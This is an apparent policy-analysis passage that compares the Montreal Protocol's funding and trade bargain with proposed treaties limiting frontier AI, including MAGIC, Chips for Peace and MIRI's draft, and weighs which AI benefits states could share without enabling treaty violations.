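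Barrett's 2003 book *Environment and Statecraft* treats the payments and the trade restrictions as complements. The payments made the treaty worthwhile for poorer countries that cared more about growth than about ozone. They don't explain why rich countries stayed in, since those countries were the ones paying. The trade restrictions gave every member a reason not to leave. This seems the most convincing reading. India and China would probably have held out for longer without the payments, but payments without trade restrictions would have left countries outside the treaty free to supply the market that members had given up.

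### What the bargain achieved, and what it cost

Every state had joined the protocol by September 2009, when Timor-Leste became a member, and the few states formed or recognised since then have also joined. Members have phased out 99.5 per cent of ozone-depleting substances, according to KT Press' *Kigali Climate Protocol Faces $1.7 Billion Funding Challenge and Unexplained Industrial Emissions* (2026). In China alone, World Bank projects removed over 219,000 tonnes of these substances in twenty years (World Bank, 2013), and the country closed its CFC factories nearly three years early.

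The Multilateral Fund's listed budgets for 1991 to 2026 total about $6.2 billion, or roughly $170 million a year. Actual spending has been lower because some budgets include money left over from earlier periods. India had received about $321 million by the end of 2024, according to UNEP. These sums are small for a worldwide treaty, but they exclude what industrialised countries spent on converting their own factories.

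The fund now also pays for cuts in hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), which replaced many of the older chemicals. HFCs do not harm the ozone layer, but they are powerful greenhouse gases, and members agreed in Kigali in 2016 to reduce them. This helped raise the budget for 2024 to 2026 to a record $965 million. For 2027 to 2029, the treaty's expert panel estimated that developing countries would need between $1.23 billion and $1.69 billion, according to allAfrica's *Rwanda*.

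In November 2026 the members agreed on a budget of $695 million, of which only $360 million was new money, allAfrica reported. The total is more than a quarter below the previous budget and little more than half of the panel's lowest estimate. A country that relied on the promise of "all agreed incremental costs" has reason to worry, although donors have often agreed on less than recipients wanted and the panel's figures are not legally binding. Developing countries have closed their CFC factories, so they can no longer threaten to keep them. But they still have most of their HFC cuts to make, and the treaty lets them argue that they cannot comply without the money.

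### How scientists caught secret CFC production

Factory audits could not detect production that nobody declared. By 2010 countries were reporting almost no production of CFC-11, a chemical used to make insulating foam. It stays in the air for about fifty years, so scientists expected its concentration to fall slowly and steadily as old foam and refrigerators leaked it. In May 2018 Stephen Montzka of the US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration and his colleagues reported in *Nature* that the fall had slowed sharply. They calculated that annual emissions had risen by about 13,000 tonnes after 2012, most likely because someone was making CFC-11 again.

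Their measurements pointed towards eastern Asia but could not identify a country. The Environmental Investigation Agency, a campaign group, then contacted Chinese foam companies, and several admitted using CFC-11 because it was cheaper than the legal alternative. In 2019 Matthew Rigby, Sunyoung Park and colleagues traced the gas more precisely. They combined models of the wind with readings from stations on the South Korean island of Jeju and the Japanese island of Hateruma, which catch air blowing from the mainland. They estimated that eastern China emitted about 7,000 tonnes a year more in 2014 to 2017 than in 2008 to 2012. Most of the increase came from around the provinces of Shandong and Hebei.

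Eastern China accounted for roughly half of the global rise in CFC-11 emissions, and the monitoring stations covered too little of the rest of the world to explain the remainder. The Chinese government inspected companies and closed some illegal operations, but it reported finding far less CFC-11 than the atmospheric estimates implied. Emissions then fell quickly, and by 2019 both the global total and eastern China's emissions had returned to about their earlier levels.

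China had accepted money to close its CFC factories, and its registered producers seem to have closed them. The violations came from people outside that arrangement, who had received no grant and so had none to lose. The episode reflects well on the treaty's monitoring because scientists could measure the air over Jeju without China's permission, but they took about six years to report that something was wrong. Monitoring is still imperfect, and KT Press reports a gap between countries' declared emissions of another gas, HFC-23, and estimates from atmospheric measurements.

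### Why the ozone bargain was easier than one on AI

A factory that gave up CFCs could usually keep selling the same refrigerator with a different chemical inside. Large chemical companies were among the businesses with the most to lose from the ban, but they could also profit from the substitutes. Under a limit on frontier AI, existing models could still do a lot of useful work, but a company that had planned to build a better one would have no permitted substitute to sell. Its government might also give up military advantages, which was not a concern with refrigerators.

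Many companies replaced CFCs with hydrochlorofluorocarbons (HCFCs), which do less damage to the ozone layer, but the treaty later banned those too. Donors then had to pay for a second conversion. In 2013 the executive committee agreed to pay China up to $385 million to end its HCFC production, according to ACHR News' *Agreement Will Eliminate China's Production of HCFCs* (2013). The agreement also covered idle factory capacity. India's worry in 1990 about depending on temporary chemicals was therefore reasonable.

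Negotiators could also roughly estimate the cost of compliance by counting factories, looking up equipment prices and using past sales to work out lost profits. Governments argued over these figures, but accountants could narrow the range. Nobody could estimate France's loss from giving up a future AI model this way, because the model's value would depend on what it turned out to be capable of and how far rivals had got. Inspectors could count the chips France left unused, but this would measure only part of the loss.

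The help also did little to make CFCs easier to produce. A refrigerator maker that learned to use a substitute was no better at making them. Some chemical plants, however, could switch between CFCs and a common HCFC, so auditors had to check what they were making. With AI, chips supplied for permitted work could also be used for forbidden training, and the same engineers could do both, so an AI fund modelled on the ozone one would have to choose its benefits much more carefully.

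Finally, secret CFC production put a gas into the air that other countries could measure. A large new data centre is also hard to hide, because it needs a lot of electricity and cooling. But a forbidden training run on chips a country already holds lawfully could look much like ordinary use from the outside, so monitors would need access to the site or the chips.

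## What do existing proposals offer states that accept limits on frontier AI?

Developing countries that joined the Montreal Protocol knew roughly what they would get. Proposals for limiting frontier AI are much vaguer about benefits, though most are fairly specific about what states would have to give up. Until someone specifies the benefits, a government can't judge what they are worth or complain that they weren't delivered.

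The idea of trading AI benefits for restraint took shape in a handful of papers from 2023 and 2024. These papers mostly sketch institutions, so it would be unfair to judge them as finished treaties. MIRI's draft of November 2025 is much closer to a finished treaty, with fifteen articles and a commentary on each. It puts the United States and China in charge.

### A promise to negotiate about sharing

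*An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti, 2023) is one of the earliest full treaty drafts. Miotti wrote it while working at Conjecture, an AI company. Members would ban civilian and military AI systems trained with more compute than a set ceiling. The ceiling is the same as in MIRI's draft, but the ban covers possessing and using such systems as well as developing them. Members would therefore have to switch off many existing models that they could keep under MIRI's draft.

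In return, Article VII commits each member to "collaborate in good-faith for the establishment of effective measures" to spread the benefits of safe AI. A government could meet this obligation by negotiating sincerely, even if it never agreed to any measures. Even Article IV of the Non-Proliferation Treaty goes further, since it commits members to facilitate the exchange of technology.

Article VII has another weakness as an inducement. It aims to distribute the benefits "globally", so a country that refused to sign would have as good a claim to them as one that signed. The treaty has no article penalising outsiders either, so a third state would have little reason to join.

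Miotti's draft gives third states more of a say than MIRI's does. All members would meet in Geneva at least once a year to review the ceiling, and would negotiate to create an agency that could later adjust it. The treaty would take effect sixty days after any two states had ratified it, so the United States and China could start without waiting for anyone else. A member could leave on six months' notice if it explained which extraordinary events had endangered its supreme interests. Apart from the ban itself, these terms make membership fairly easy to accept, but they do not compensate states for what they give up under the ban.

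### Sharing the work of one laboratory

A more ambitious plan would let members share in the AI they had agreed not to build separately. *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis, 2023) proposed a single, highly secure institution with a worldwide monopoly on developing advanced AI. Members would order cloud companies to block large training runs outside it. The United States and China might champion the project with an initial group of supporters, but other countries would need an early and credible promise that they could join.

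Members would share whatever the consortium produced. Hausenloy and colleagues expect the first benefits to be scientific results, perhaps medical treatments found by AI systems built only for that purpose. If the consortium later learned to build powerful general systems safely, members would also share the economic gains. In some versions of the plan, researchers elsewhere could use a shared computing facility over the internet. Countries that would otherwise have no part in the race would also gain some influence over how the technology developed.

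This is a better inducement than Miotti's because the benefits go to members. The consortium can also give a scientific result to one more country at almost no cost. But that makes results hard to keep from outsiders, and few governments would want to deny a cancer treatment to patients whose country had not signed.

The consortium could withhold the larger economic gains more easily, but those gains might never arrive. It would stop building whenever it could not show that its systems were safe, and wait for a breakthrough. A third state would give up its own programme immediately in return for a share in research that might fail. The value of q in the condition for joining set out earlier would therefore be low even if every government meant to keep its word.

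Hausenloy and colleagues give no voting rules or terms for leaving, and they set aside political feasibility. They accept that security may require that many countries join the ban but only a few take part in the most advanced research. Most members would then have to trust those few to report honestly on what they had made. Countries that stayed out, and members that broke the rules, would face export controls on AI chips, chip designs and manufacturing equipment. They cite the Montreal Protocol as a precedent but do not mention the fund that helped bring in India and China.

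*International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) describes a more modest form of sharing through a Frontier AI Collaborative, a partnership of governments and companies that would help poorer societies get access to advanced AI. Its models include Gavi, which supplies vaccines to poor countries, and the International Atomic Energy Agency's reserve of nuclear fuel.

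The Collaborative is mainly a development scheme. Ho and colleagues suggest "more speculatively" that access to AI could encourage states to accept a system of rules, but they would have a separate organisation set those rules. They list persuading states to participate as one of that organisation's main challenges. The Collaborative could help meet this challenge only if it limited its help to countries that followed the rules, and it would then have to turn away some of the people it was set up to serve.

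They also warn that many of these societies lack the infrastructure and training to use advanced AI. A health ministry can do little with access to a model if its clinics have no reliable electricity or internet. An offer to such a country might have to begin with power lines and training, which cost far more than a few million queries to a model.

### Access to other members' markets

*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager et al., 2023) proposes an International AI Organization that would certify countries, rather than individual companies, for regulating civilian AI to an agreed standard. Members would ban imports from uncertified countries if AI had been used in the supply chain, and could also refuse to sell those countries specialised chips.

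Aviation already works somewhat like this. If a country's aviation authority falls short of international safety standards, the United States stops that country's airlines from opening new routes to American airports. The airlines then have a reason to press their own government to meet the standards.

This kind of inducement needs no funding, and it gets stronger with every country that joins, as the Montreal Protocol's trade restrictions did. But for a country that already sells freely to members, it amounts to a threat of losing access to their markets. It would also be hard to enforce, because customs officers who can find CFCs in a refrigerator can't tell whether an uncertified model helped design its compressor. Members could more easily ban AI services sold directly by companies in uncertified countries.

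The certification scheme requires regulation, which a country can introduce while its companies go on building better models. If the standard required those companies to stop, a country such as France would have to give up much more to be certified, and continued access to markets might not be enough to make up for it.

### Chips for Peace

*Chips for Peace* (O'Keefe 2024) proposes the closest AI counterpart to the ozone bargain. Members would commit to regulate frontier AI at home, share its benefits, and stop non-members from undermining the arrangement.

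The regulations would cover only models capable of contributing to a catastrophe, for example by helping someone make a biological weapon. Each country could decide how to treat other models. Even a dangerous model might be allowed with the right safeguards, so companies could keep developing frontier AI. This is a much smaller sacrifice than the halt MIRI proposes, so a given benefit would compensate for more of it.

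Countries that stood to gain most from frontier AI would have to contribute to programmes for the others. Recipients could choose among subsidised access to models, help adapting them to local needs, computing capacity reserved for running them, support for building their own expertise, and cash. O'Keefe wants likely recipients to take the lead in defining these benefits, partly because some developing countries feel that the IAEA's help with nuclear technology has fallen short of its promises. He gives no amounts or formula for contributions, and admits that nobody is close to knowing what an attractive and fair scheme would look like.

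Members would negotiate safety standards, and a central organisation would publish them. Each government would write them into its own law, while international inspectors and other members checked the results. A country that broke the rules could be expelled and lose access to frontier chips and software. Members would also use export controls to keep chips, and perhaps cloud computing and the weights of risky models, from countries that never joined.

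Expulsion would be a serious punishment for a country that imported all its chips, but it would be useless against the United States, the most important donor. If the United States contributed less than it had promised, the other members could hardly expel it, because they would cut themselves off from Nvidia's chips. Members therefore have a duty to share, but the only penalty works mainly against the countries that are supposed to receive the benefits.

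O'Keefe's plan also differs from a US–China treaty in who would lead it. The United States and its democratic allies would form the core because they contribute more than 90 per cent of the value of the AI chip supply chain. He left open whether China might join, and expected it to compete by offering technology with fewer conditions. Making China a joint sponsor would prevent this only if both powers insisted on the same conditions. Otherwise a third state could turn to whichever sponsor demanded less, much as Egypt found a reactor supplier that did not require the Additional Protocol.

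### What MIRI's draft gives its members

Under MIRI's draft treaty, only members could own or operate AI chips in quantities that might lead to superintelligence if unsupervised. Members could buy chips from each other, and the treaty's technical body would approve these sales by default. They could run existing models on the chips under inspection. The draft also permits and encourages research on applications such as medical diagnosis and drug discovery. The technical body could exempt some safe applications, including self-driving vehicles, from the limits on training.

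This permits members to buy and use AI but does not require any government to supply it. The articles provide no fund or free computing time. They do not guarantee that chips will be plentiful, because the United States and China could jointly cap annual production. Members would also have no right to one another's models. Under the article on testing, they "will not gain access to AI models they did not train" unless the owner agrees.

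The more generous offers mentioned earlier, access to computing clusters and cost-sharing for poorer members, come from an online post by the MIRI Technical Governance Team. Members could use the clusters for socially beneficial purposes, and the founders would do much of the expensive early monitoring before smaller countries joined. No article in the treaty itself commits anyone to any of this.

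In the paper that accompanies the articles, Scher and colleagues mention "security and access to AI infrastructure" as benefits that could encourage states to take part, but they don't explain what the security would consist of. They also sketch one hypothetical, gradual path to such a treaty, which includes pooling resources so that countries could benefit from AI without running their own programmes.

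One article does help poorer members with costs. The members of the treaty's governing council, at first only the United States and China, would pay the central organisation's regular budget. Other countries would still have to bear the cost of obeying the treaty at home.

Complying could be a considerable burden. Each member would have 120 days to find its large clusters of chips, move them into declared facilities and register them. A university with three standard eight-chip Nvidia servers in one building would have a cluster large enough to count. The government would then have to update the register every 90 days and normally give two weeks' notice before moving any AI chips. It would also need an agency to keep in touch with researchers who work close to forbidden topics and to punish those who worked on them.

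### Who would run it

The treaty's Executive Council would begin with two members, the United States and China. It would set policy, approve special inspections and appoint the head of the technical body. It could act only if both agreed, and either could veto the technical body's decisions. The two countries could invite other treaty members to join their discussions, but not to vote.

Scher and colleagues would keep the council small because AI changes quickly, and a body of 190 governments might take years to lower a threshold that had become unsafe. They expect the council to expand, perhaps to include countries with particular leverage over AI development, but leave the choice to negotiation. A chip supplier such as the Netherlands might therefore win a seat in return for joining the treaty, but most countries would have nothing comparable to bargain with.

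If France joined without a seat, Mistral would need written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the data centre to train a medium-sized model within the limits, and either country's inspectors could refuse. Mistral would also have to let the technical body examine its code and training data, with safeguards against copying. The technical body would share information about the training run with Washington and Beijing, whose companies compete with Mistral.

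The rules on inspections are also unequal. Any member could request a challenge inspection, which is a short-notice search of a suspected site, and the host country would have to admit the inspectors within 24 hours. But the Executive Council would have to approve the inspection by consensus, so the United States or China could block a search of its own territory, but France could not. The two powers would rely partly on their own intelligence services to watch each other. The technical body would also have to pass them everything it learned, though it would have no such duty to France.

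The Executive Council could also amend the treaty for everyone. Other members could recommend changes and attend a review conference every three years, but an amendment would take effect as soon as the United States and China agreed on it. The two powers could therefore delete a favorable article on computing access a year after third states had negotiated it. By contrast, donors cannot outvote the developing countries on the committee that runs the Montreal Protocol's fund.

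### What would happen to states that refused or left

The draft specifies penalties much more precisely than benefits. The technical body would normally refuse permission to sell AI chips or chipmaking equipment to a country outside the treaty. It would also have to authorise and track sales of other advanced chips to outsiders. These include any chip made with 28-nanometre technology or better, which covers the processors in modern laptops and phones. For a country with no AI industry, the risk of losing ordinary electronics could be a stronger reason to join than anything to do with AI.

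The MIRI Technical Governance Team would add import bans on AI services from non-member countries and restrictions on the raw materials and other inputs needed to make AI hardware. The import bans would protect companies inside the treaty from competitors with lower safety costs. Like the offers of computing time and cost-sharing, they appear in the team's post but not in the treaty's articles.

The escalating measures described earlier would apply only to projects that threaten to produce superintelligence. They include visa bans, an appeal to the UN Security Council and, as a last resort, military attacks on the hardware. A member that used force would have to explain its action publicly and stop once the threat had passed, and it could not annex territory. The Executive Council would review the action, and other members would promise not to retaliate if the action met the treaty's conditions.

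A country that refused to sign could avoid these measures only by staying within training limits it had never accepted, because under the draft, unauthorised development above them "shall be assumed to have the aim of creating artificial superintelligence". A French company that trained a new model with half the computing power used for DeepSeek-R1 would exceed those limits, and could expose France to sanctions or worse whether or not France had joined.

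The articles would let outsiders rent AI chips located in member countries, under the same monitoring as other users. Scher and colleagues give the coalition the option of banning such rentals, as well as remote access to AI models. A country without large data centres might get most of the practical benefit of membership by renting, without having inspectors on its own soil.

A country would lose far more by leaving than by never joining. During the twelve-month notice period, a member would have to move its large chip clusters and advanced chipmaking equipment abroad to a place the Executive Council approved, or make them permanently unusable. This addresses O'Keefe's concern that a country might collect chips as a reward for joining and then leave with them. But the rule also applies to chips the country owned before it joined. A government unsure it would want to remain a member for decades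 might prefer to stay out and let its existing chips wear out slowly.

The exit terms would be especially hard on chip suppliers. If South Korea withdrew, it would lose the use of the factories on which much of its economy depends. Scher and colleagues suggest that Taiwan could accept the AI treaty's obligations through a special arrangement, similar to the way it accepts inspections under the Non-Proliferation Treaty without being a party. Finke's four-month notice period would be easier for suppliers to accept, but MIRI wants to prevent a departing country from gaining any lead.

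### Would nearly all states join?

Scher and colleagues argue that a coalition that includes the United States and China "would likely be able to attract nearly all other states". They point to the two countries' political influence and lead in AI. Benefits could encourage reluctant states to join, and economic sanctions could follow if necessary.

They describe the right to make, own and use AI chips as a positive incentive to join. It would be an incentive for some of the dozens of countries that American export controls cover, if Washington were willing to let them buy the chips. For most other countries it would be closer to a threat, in the sense defined earlier, because they can already buy chips without letting foreign inspectors into their data centres.

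Suppose the imaginary state used earlier can buy chips freely today, and that this is worth 10 to it. If it joined the treaty, it would keep the 10 but bear costs of 4, leaving 6. If it refused, it might still get 7 by renting computing power from member countries, so it would stay out. If the coalition also banned renting, refusing would be worth nothing and the state would join, but it would be worse off than before the treaty, setting aside any gain in safety. Paying the state 2 would bring it in without a ban on renting, since joining would then be worth 8, but the draft contains no such payment.

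So the claim rests more on the penalties than on the offer, though it could still be right. Similar threats helped to bring countries into the Montreal Protocol and the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Most countries have no frontier AI to give up and would be badly hurt by losing access to advanced chips, so it is quite plausible that the United States and China could get most of them to sign if they acted together.

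The claim is weakest for the countries that could do the treaty the most damage. Scher and colleagues concede that the permanent members of the UN Security Council, and other countries with large economies or armed forces, will join only if the agreement suits their interests. France and Britain are both permanent members, and their nuclear weapons make a threat to attack their data centres hard to believe. The US and China could still refuse to sell them chips, but would need the cooperation of the Netherlands, a close ally of France and Britain.

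The draft assumes that many governments would be seriously worried about superintelligence by the time anyone signed it. A French government that shared this worry would see its own restraint as part of what kept France safe, and might accept quite harsh terms. But it would accept them mainly out of fear, and the offer of supervised chips would add little. If France were less worried than Washington and Beijing, only the draft's penalties would be left to persuade it to sign.

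Getting "nearly all" countries to join may also not be enough. The Non-Proliferation Treaty has 191 members, but four countries outside it have nuclear weapons. Scher and colleagues compare even one superintelligence built by a non-member to a full-scale nuclear war. By that standard, having four non-member countries able to build one would be a disaster unless the coalition could deny them chips or stop their projects by force.

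### Which proposals make sharing a duty?

| Proposal | What it offers | What a state accepts | Who decides | If a state refuses or leaves | Is sharing an enforceable duty? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier AI Collaborative (2023) | Access to advanced AI for poorer societies | Possibly, rules set by a separate body | A partnership of governments and companies | It might miss out on access | No, sharing is an aim |
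| MAGIC (2023) | Scientific results, and later a share of economic gains | A ban on advanced AI outside one institution | Members, with voting rules left open | Export controls on chips and chipmaking equipment; no exit terms | No, members are promised a share but have no way to claim it |
| Global compute cap (2023) | Efforts to spread AI benefits worldwide | A ban on developing or using AI above a ceiling | Members, at yearly conferences | No penalty for refusing; exit after six months | No, members must only cooperate in good faith |
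| Certification scheme (2023) | Access to members' markets | National regulation that meets agreed standards | An International AI Organization | Import bans, and possibly loss of chip supplies | No, it offers trade instead of sharing |
| Chips for Peace (2024) | AI access, computing capacity, expertise or cash | Safety regulation and export controls | Members negotiate common standards | Loss of access to frontier chips and software | Partly: the main beneficiaries must contribute, but nobody can easily make them |
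| MIRI draft (2025) | Permission to buy chips and use existing AI under supervision | A halt to frontier development, with inspections | The United States and China, by consensus | Loss of chip supplies, and action against prohibited projects; a departing state gives up its large clusters | No, the articles contain no duty to supply anything |

None of these proposals would let a third state compel the United States and China to deliver what they promise. MIRI's draft could come closer with little rewriting, since MIRI already favours access to computing clusters and help for poorer members. A treaty article could provide for both, specify how much computing time each member would receive, and require the recipients' consent to any change. The two powers would then give up some of the control that the two-member council was designed to protect.

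## Which AI benefits could be shared without helping states to break the limits?

Adding an article that guaranteed each member some computing time would make MIRI's draft treaty more attractive to join. But a member could use that time to train a forbidden model, so the United States and China would have to choose carefully what they offered.

Dennis and colleagues sort the possible benefits into development resources, access to AI systems, and financial proceeds. Development resources are what a country needs to build AI itself: chips or computing time, skilled people, data, and knowledge of training methods. Access means using a model that someone else has built, through an app, through an API (an interface that lets other software send requests to the model), or by downloading its weights. Financial proceeds are money, such as a share of AI companies' profits.

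Their main worry is misuse, for example by someone seeking help with a cyberattack or a biological weapon. The two powers would share that worry, but they would also have to ask whether a benefit could help a state exceed the training limits. A benefit can pose one of these risks without the other. A model that is good at finding software flaws may be little help in training a larger model, while a shipment of chips that poses no direct threat to anyone could be enough for a state to break the treaty.

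### Using a model that someone else built

With remote access, the provider keeps the model and the chips, and the recipient sends requests over the internet. Governments could pay for the accounts, or companies could charge less in member countries. But people elsewhere might disguise their location to get the lower price, which would make the discount a weaker reason to join.

A model's provider can filter its answers, watch for misuse and cut off a user at any time. In *Sharing the AI Windfall*, Justen adds that the provider can limit how fast the model runs or how many copies run at once. But how to give many people access without spreading dangerous capabilities is still an open research question, according to *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025). The paper suggests API access with light monitoring as one possible answer.

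Remote users cannot copy the weights, but they can collect a model's answers and train another model on them. This might let a state get a more capable model from a training run that stayed below the ceiling. The provider could look for customers who make an unusual number of requests, but a government that spread its requests over thousands of accounts would be harder to notice.

Some recipients will not want to send hospital or military records abroad. For them, the provider could install the model on machines in the recipient's own country, where it would keep working if the internet connection failed. However, a government that holds the machines has a much better chance of copying the weights, even if the provider has encrypted them. If it succeeded, the provider could no longer cut off its access to the model.

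Publishing a model's weights gives recipients the most freedom. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) argues that it lets people in developing regions study and adapt frontier AI, but that this does not settle whether a developer should release any particular model. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) proposes several levels of openness, with developers sharing more capable models only if they have shown them to be safe. That is sensible, but developers cannot recall published weights if they turn out to be wrong about a model's safety.

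Scher and colleagues estimate that by mid-2025 between 50 and 100 models had been trained with more than 10²⁴ FLOP. Many had open weights, and nobody could realistically stop people from using them. The MIRI draft therefore limits further training of any model that predates the treaty to 10²³ FLOP, a tenth of the ceiling for a new model. Publishing the weights of one more model of similar ability would add little danger, but it would do little to persuade countries to join, since they could download it without joining.

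Justen also suggests sharing models one to three generations behind the best, or narrow models built for a single purpose such as healthcare. Narrow models are easier to test, and they pose little threat to a limit on general-purpose AI, because a system that reads X-rays is no use for designing a better chatbot. Some need more care, because a model that helps design medicines might also help design poisons.

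### How quickly could shared chips break the limit?

Computing power is more useful than access to any one model because the recipient can use it to run models, adapt them or train new ones. That makes it much riskier to share. If an H100 delivers 5 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, as assumed earlier, one chip would need 2 × 10⁹ seconds to perform the 10²⁴ operations the draft allows in a training run. That is about 23,000 days. More chips divide the work between them, so

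days to reach the ceiling ≈ 23,000 ÷ number of chips

Sixteen chips would therefore need four years, but a shared national cluster of 10,000 chips, worth roughly $310 million at 2025 prices, would need 2.3 days.

| H100s used | Further training of an old model (10²³ FLOP) | Training ceiling (10²⁴ FLOP) | A run 100 times the ceiling (10²⁶ FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 145 days | 4 years | 396 years |
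| 100 | 23 days | 231 days | 63 years |
| 1,000 | 2.3 days | 23 days | 6.3 years |
| 10,000 | 5.6 hours | 2.3 days | 231 days |

Scher and colleagues calculate two years for sixteen chips because they assume that the chips use less precise numbers and so run twice as fast. On that assumption, the national cluster would need little more than a day. It would take longer in practice, since engineers have to connect the chips, prepare the data and recover from faults, but an inspector who visited once a month would still be far too late. A cluster would need to have fewer than about 770 chips to be safe for thirty days without supervision.

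A state could also cheat slowly. If it diverted 1 per cent of its 10,000 chips, it would reach the ceiling in under eight months while the other 99 per cent did the promised work. Inspectors would therefore have to account for almost everything the cluster did.

A state that reached the ceiling would still be behind the frontier. Even with all 10,000 chips, a training run a hundred times larger than the ceiling would take most of a year, and other members might well notice and respond in that time. But this margin could shrink. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing needed to reach a given level of ability falls threefold each year. If that continued for four years despite the draft's ban on research into such improvements, a run at the ceiling would reach a level of ability that takes about eighty times as much computing today.

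*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) discusses redistributing compute to poorer countries as a way to reduce inequality. It also notes that spreading computing capacity to many states could make it harder to coordinate on responsible use. Coordination could become harder even if every recipient were honest, because each new cluster would be another site to inspect.

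### Can inspectors tell running a model from training one?

The two powers could reduce the risk by supplying chips for inference only. During large-scale training, the chips constantly exchange results as they adjust a shared set of weights. When people use a finished model, separate groups of chips can answer different requests with much less communication. If inspectors connected the groups with slow cables, the chips could still run a model, but training one would be very hard.

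The MIRI draft would combine such restrictions with cameras, power-use measurements and on-site inspectors. Operators would also declare what they had run on their chips, and inspectors could rerun some of those jobs to check whether the results matched.

Slow cables would restrict training much less if researchers learned to train large models over ordinary internet connections, so the draft bans research into methods that would allow this outside monitored sites. Reinforcement learning also makes it harder to distinguish training from ordinary use. The model makes many attempts at a task before the developer adjusts its weights, and those attempts look much like ordinary use.

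In their November 2025 draft, Scher and colleagues described research on verifying AI as "nascent". They thought that owners could probably get round remote monitoring on existing chips, so members would need to station inspectors permanently on site or turn the chips off. They considered two to five more years the most relevant estimate for developing chips with built-in controls that could withstand a capable state, though less secure versions might take only months. On that timetable, the stronger controls would arrive in late 2027 at the earliest, and manufacturers would then have to produce new chips or engineers modify old ones. So a government that gave away 10,000 chips in 2026 would have to send inspectors with them.

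The recipient would bear some of the consequences of this immaturity. If the treaty's technical body decided it could no longer verify what a cluster was doing, the draft would require the owner to power the cluster off, even if the owner had done nothing wrong.

It is harder still to check what a permitted model is being used for. A state could use it to help with forbidden AI research without doing any training. In August 2025, Scher and colleagues thought that existing models were not obviously capable enough to speed up work on superintelligence much. That judgement is now more than a year old and becomes less reassuring with each new generation of models.

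Instead of exporting chips, the two powers could give members computing time over the cloud. Dennis and colleagues point out that cloud companies can increase, reduce or withdraw access, and could classify customers' work to detect the training of risky models. The companies could also offer a platform of ready-made tools, which gives customers less control than renting the hardware directly. Members would depend on the supplier, but for many purposes the computing time would be as useful as a data centre of their own.

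### Skills, data and training methods

Chips are of little use without people who can run them. Rich countries could pay for university partnerships, research grants and training centres, which would help recipients adapt AI to local needs. Recipients would also have to create jobs for the people trained, who might otherwise leave. In 2022 only about a fifth of AI researchers trained in India stayed there, according to figures that Dennis and colleagues cite.

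A skill can't be withdrawn once someone has learned it. A. Q. Khan learned about uranium centrifuges while working in the Netherlands, then used that knowledge in Pakistan's nuclear weapons program. The MIRI draft forbids members to teach prohibited research. A course on using AI to diagnose tuberculosis would clearly be acceptable, and one on making general-purpose models cheaper to train would not. A course on managing a large computing cluster would be a harder case, because a hospital network and a secret training project both need people with that skill.

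Some data is also safer to share than other data. Cohere, a Canadian AI company, has published a dataset covering dozens of neglected languages, which can help local developers without bringing anyone much closer to superintelligence. *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2026) proposes "controlled cross-border flows of compute, algorithms, data, and applications" to narrow the gap between countries. Under a treaty like MIRI's, applications could move fairly freely, but members would be trying to suppress new training algorithms.

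The table compares the main options on the assumption that the recipient might later cheat or leave.

| Benefit | What the recipient gains | Main risk to the limits | Can the provider withdraw it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remote access to a model | A strong model without buying chips | Training another model on its answers | Yes, immediately |
| Model hosted in the country | Sensitive data stays at home | Copying the weights | Yes, unless the state has copied the weights |
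| Released weights | Freedom to study and adapt the model | Further training beyond the limit | No |
| Older or narrow models | Help with everyday or specialised tasks | Low for narrow models, higher for general ones | Only if the provider keeps the weights |
| Supervised chips | Local computing power for many uses | Forbidden training, within days on a large cluster | Yes, if it can disable or remove them |
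| Training of specialists | Lasting local skills | Skills that a secret project could use | No |
| Money from a fund | Freedom to choose what to buy | Low while inspectors track chips | Only future payments |

### The Oxford framework

Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (2025), in *AI Benefit-Sharing Framework*, include safety in their definition of benefit-sharing, which is the fair distribution of AI's opportunities and gains "under conditions of safety". Their University of Oxford framework combines redistributing economic gains, transferring technology and skills, and preventing the spread of dangerous capabilities. Dennis and colleagues instead treat the spread of dangerous capabilities as one of several problems that any scheme would have to deal with. Under the Oxford definition, giving a state 10,000 unsupervised chips would not count as benefit-sharing, however generous the gift.

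*Advancing safe and beneficial AI adoption in Global Majority countries* (2025), a post from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, drew on a workshop to suggest some practical mechanisms in its recommendations for India's AI summit in February 2026. One was a shared public service offering efficient basic models, data in many languages, and credits for computing time. India's national supercomputers could host the first centre, which would also train developers and government staff from partner countries. The post also suggested open licences with safeguards and pooling patents, as health organisations have done to make medicines more widely available.

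Most of this would fit inside a treaty like MIRI's. Credits on an Indian supercomputer would be easier to supervise than chips spread across partner countries, and a small model that runs cheaply may be more useful to a rural clinic than the most capable one. Licences that forbid dangerous uses would offer less protection. They may restrain a company that could lose customers, but they would do little to deter a government already prepared to break a treaty.

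The framework is mainly meant to help countries that AI might otherwise leave behind. A US–China treaty would also have to win over France and the Netherlands, but a fair scheme would probably give them low priority.

### Why states want the benefits that are hardest to share

Governments tend to value a benefit more if they can adapt it, use it without asking permission and keep it if they fall out with the supplier. The same features would help a state that wanted to break the treaty, just as an enrichment plant is both more useful and more dangerous than a delivery of reactor fuel. Supervision reduces the danger, but also some of the independence that makes the benefit attractive. Dennis and colleagues see the same conflict in chips with built-in monitoring, which would put outside controls on countries that wanted AI resources partly to depend less on others.

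France can already use many foreign AI models, so free accounts would be worth little to it. It might value 10,000 chips that it could use as it liked, but the United States and China could not safely offer them. A supervised cluster would be safer, but each added restriction would make it worth less to France.

Poorer countries have needs that are easier to meet safely. About a third of the world's population has no reliable internet access, and in sub-Saharan Africa only 37 per cent of people were online in 2023. Fibre-optic cables, mobile masts and affordable phones would make existing AI far more useful there without supplying the computing power needed to train new models. Donors can also provide them only to member countries, which makes them a better reward than publishing weights. They are expensive and slow to build, but Dennis and colleagues recommend starting now, since the risks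 are low and people would benefit even if they never used AI.

### Who would pay into an AI fund, and who would be paid?

A government that received money could spend it on whatever it needed most, such as hospitals, computing time or paying off debt. It could also hire AI researchers, but as long as inspectors tracked the world's chips, it would struggle to buy a secret cluster for them. Donors could pay in instalments, as the ozone fund did with India, and stop if inspectors found a violation.

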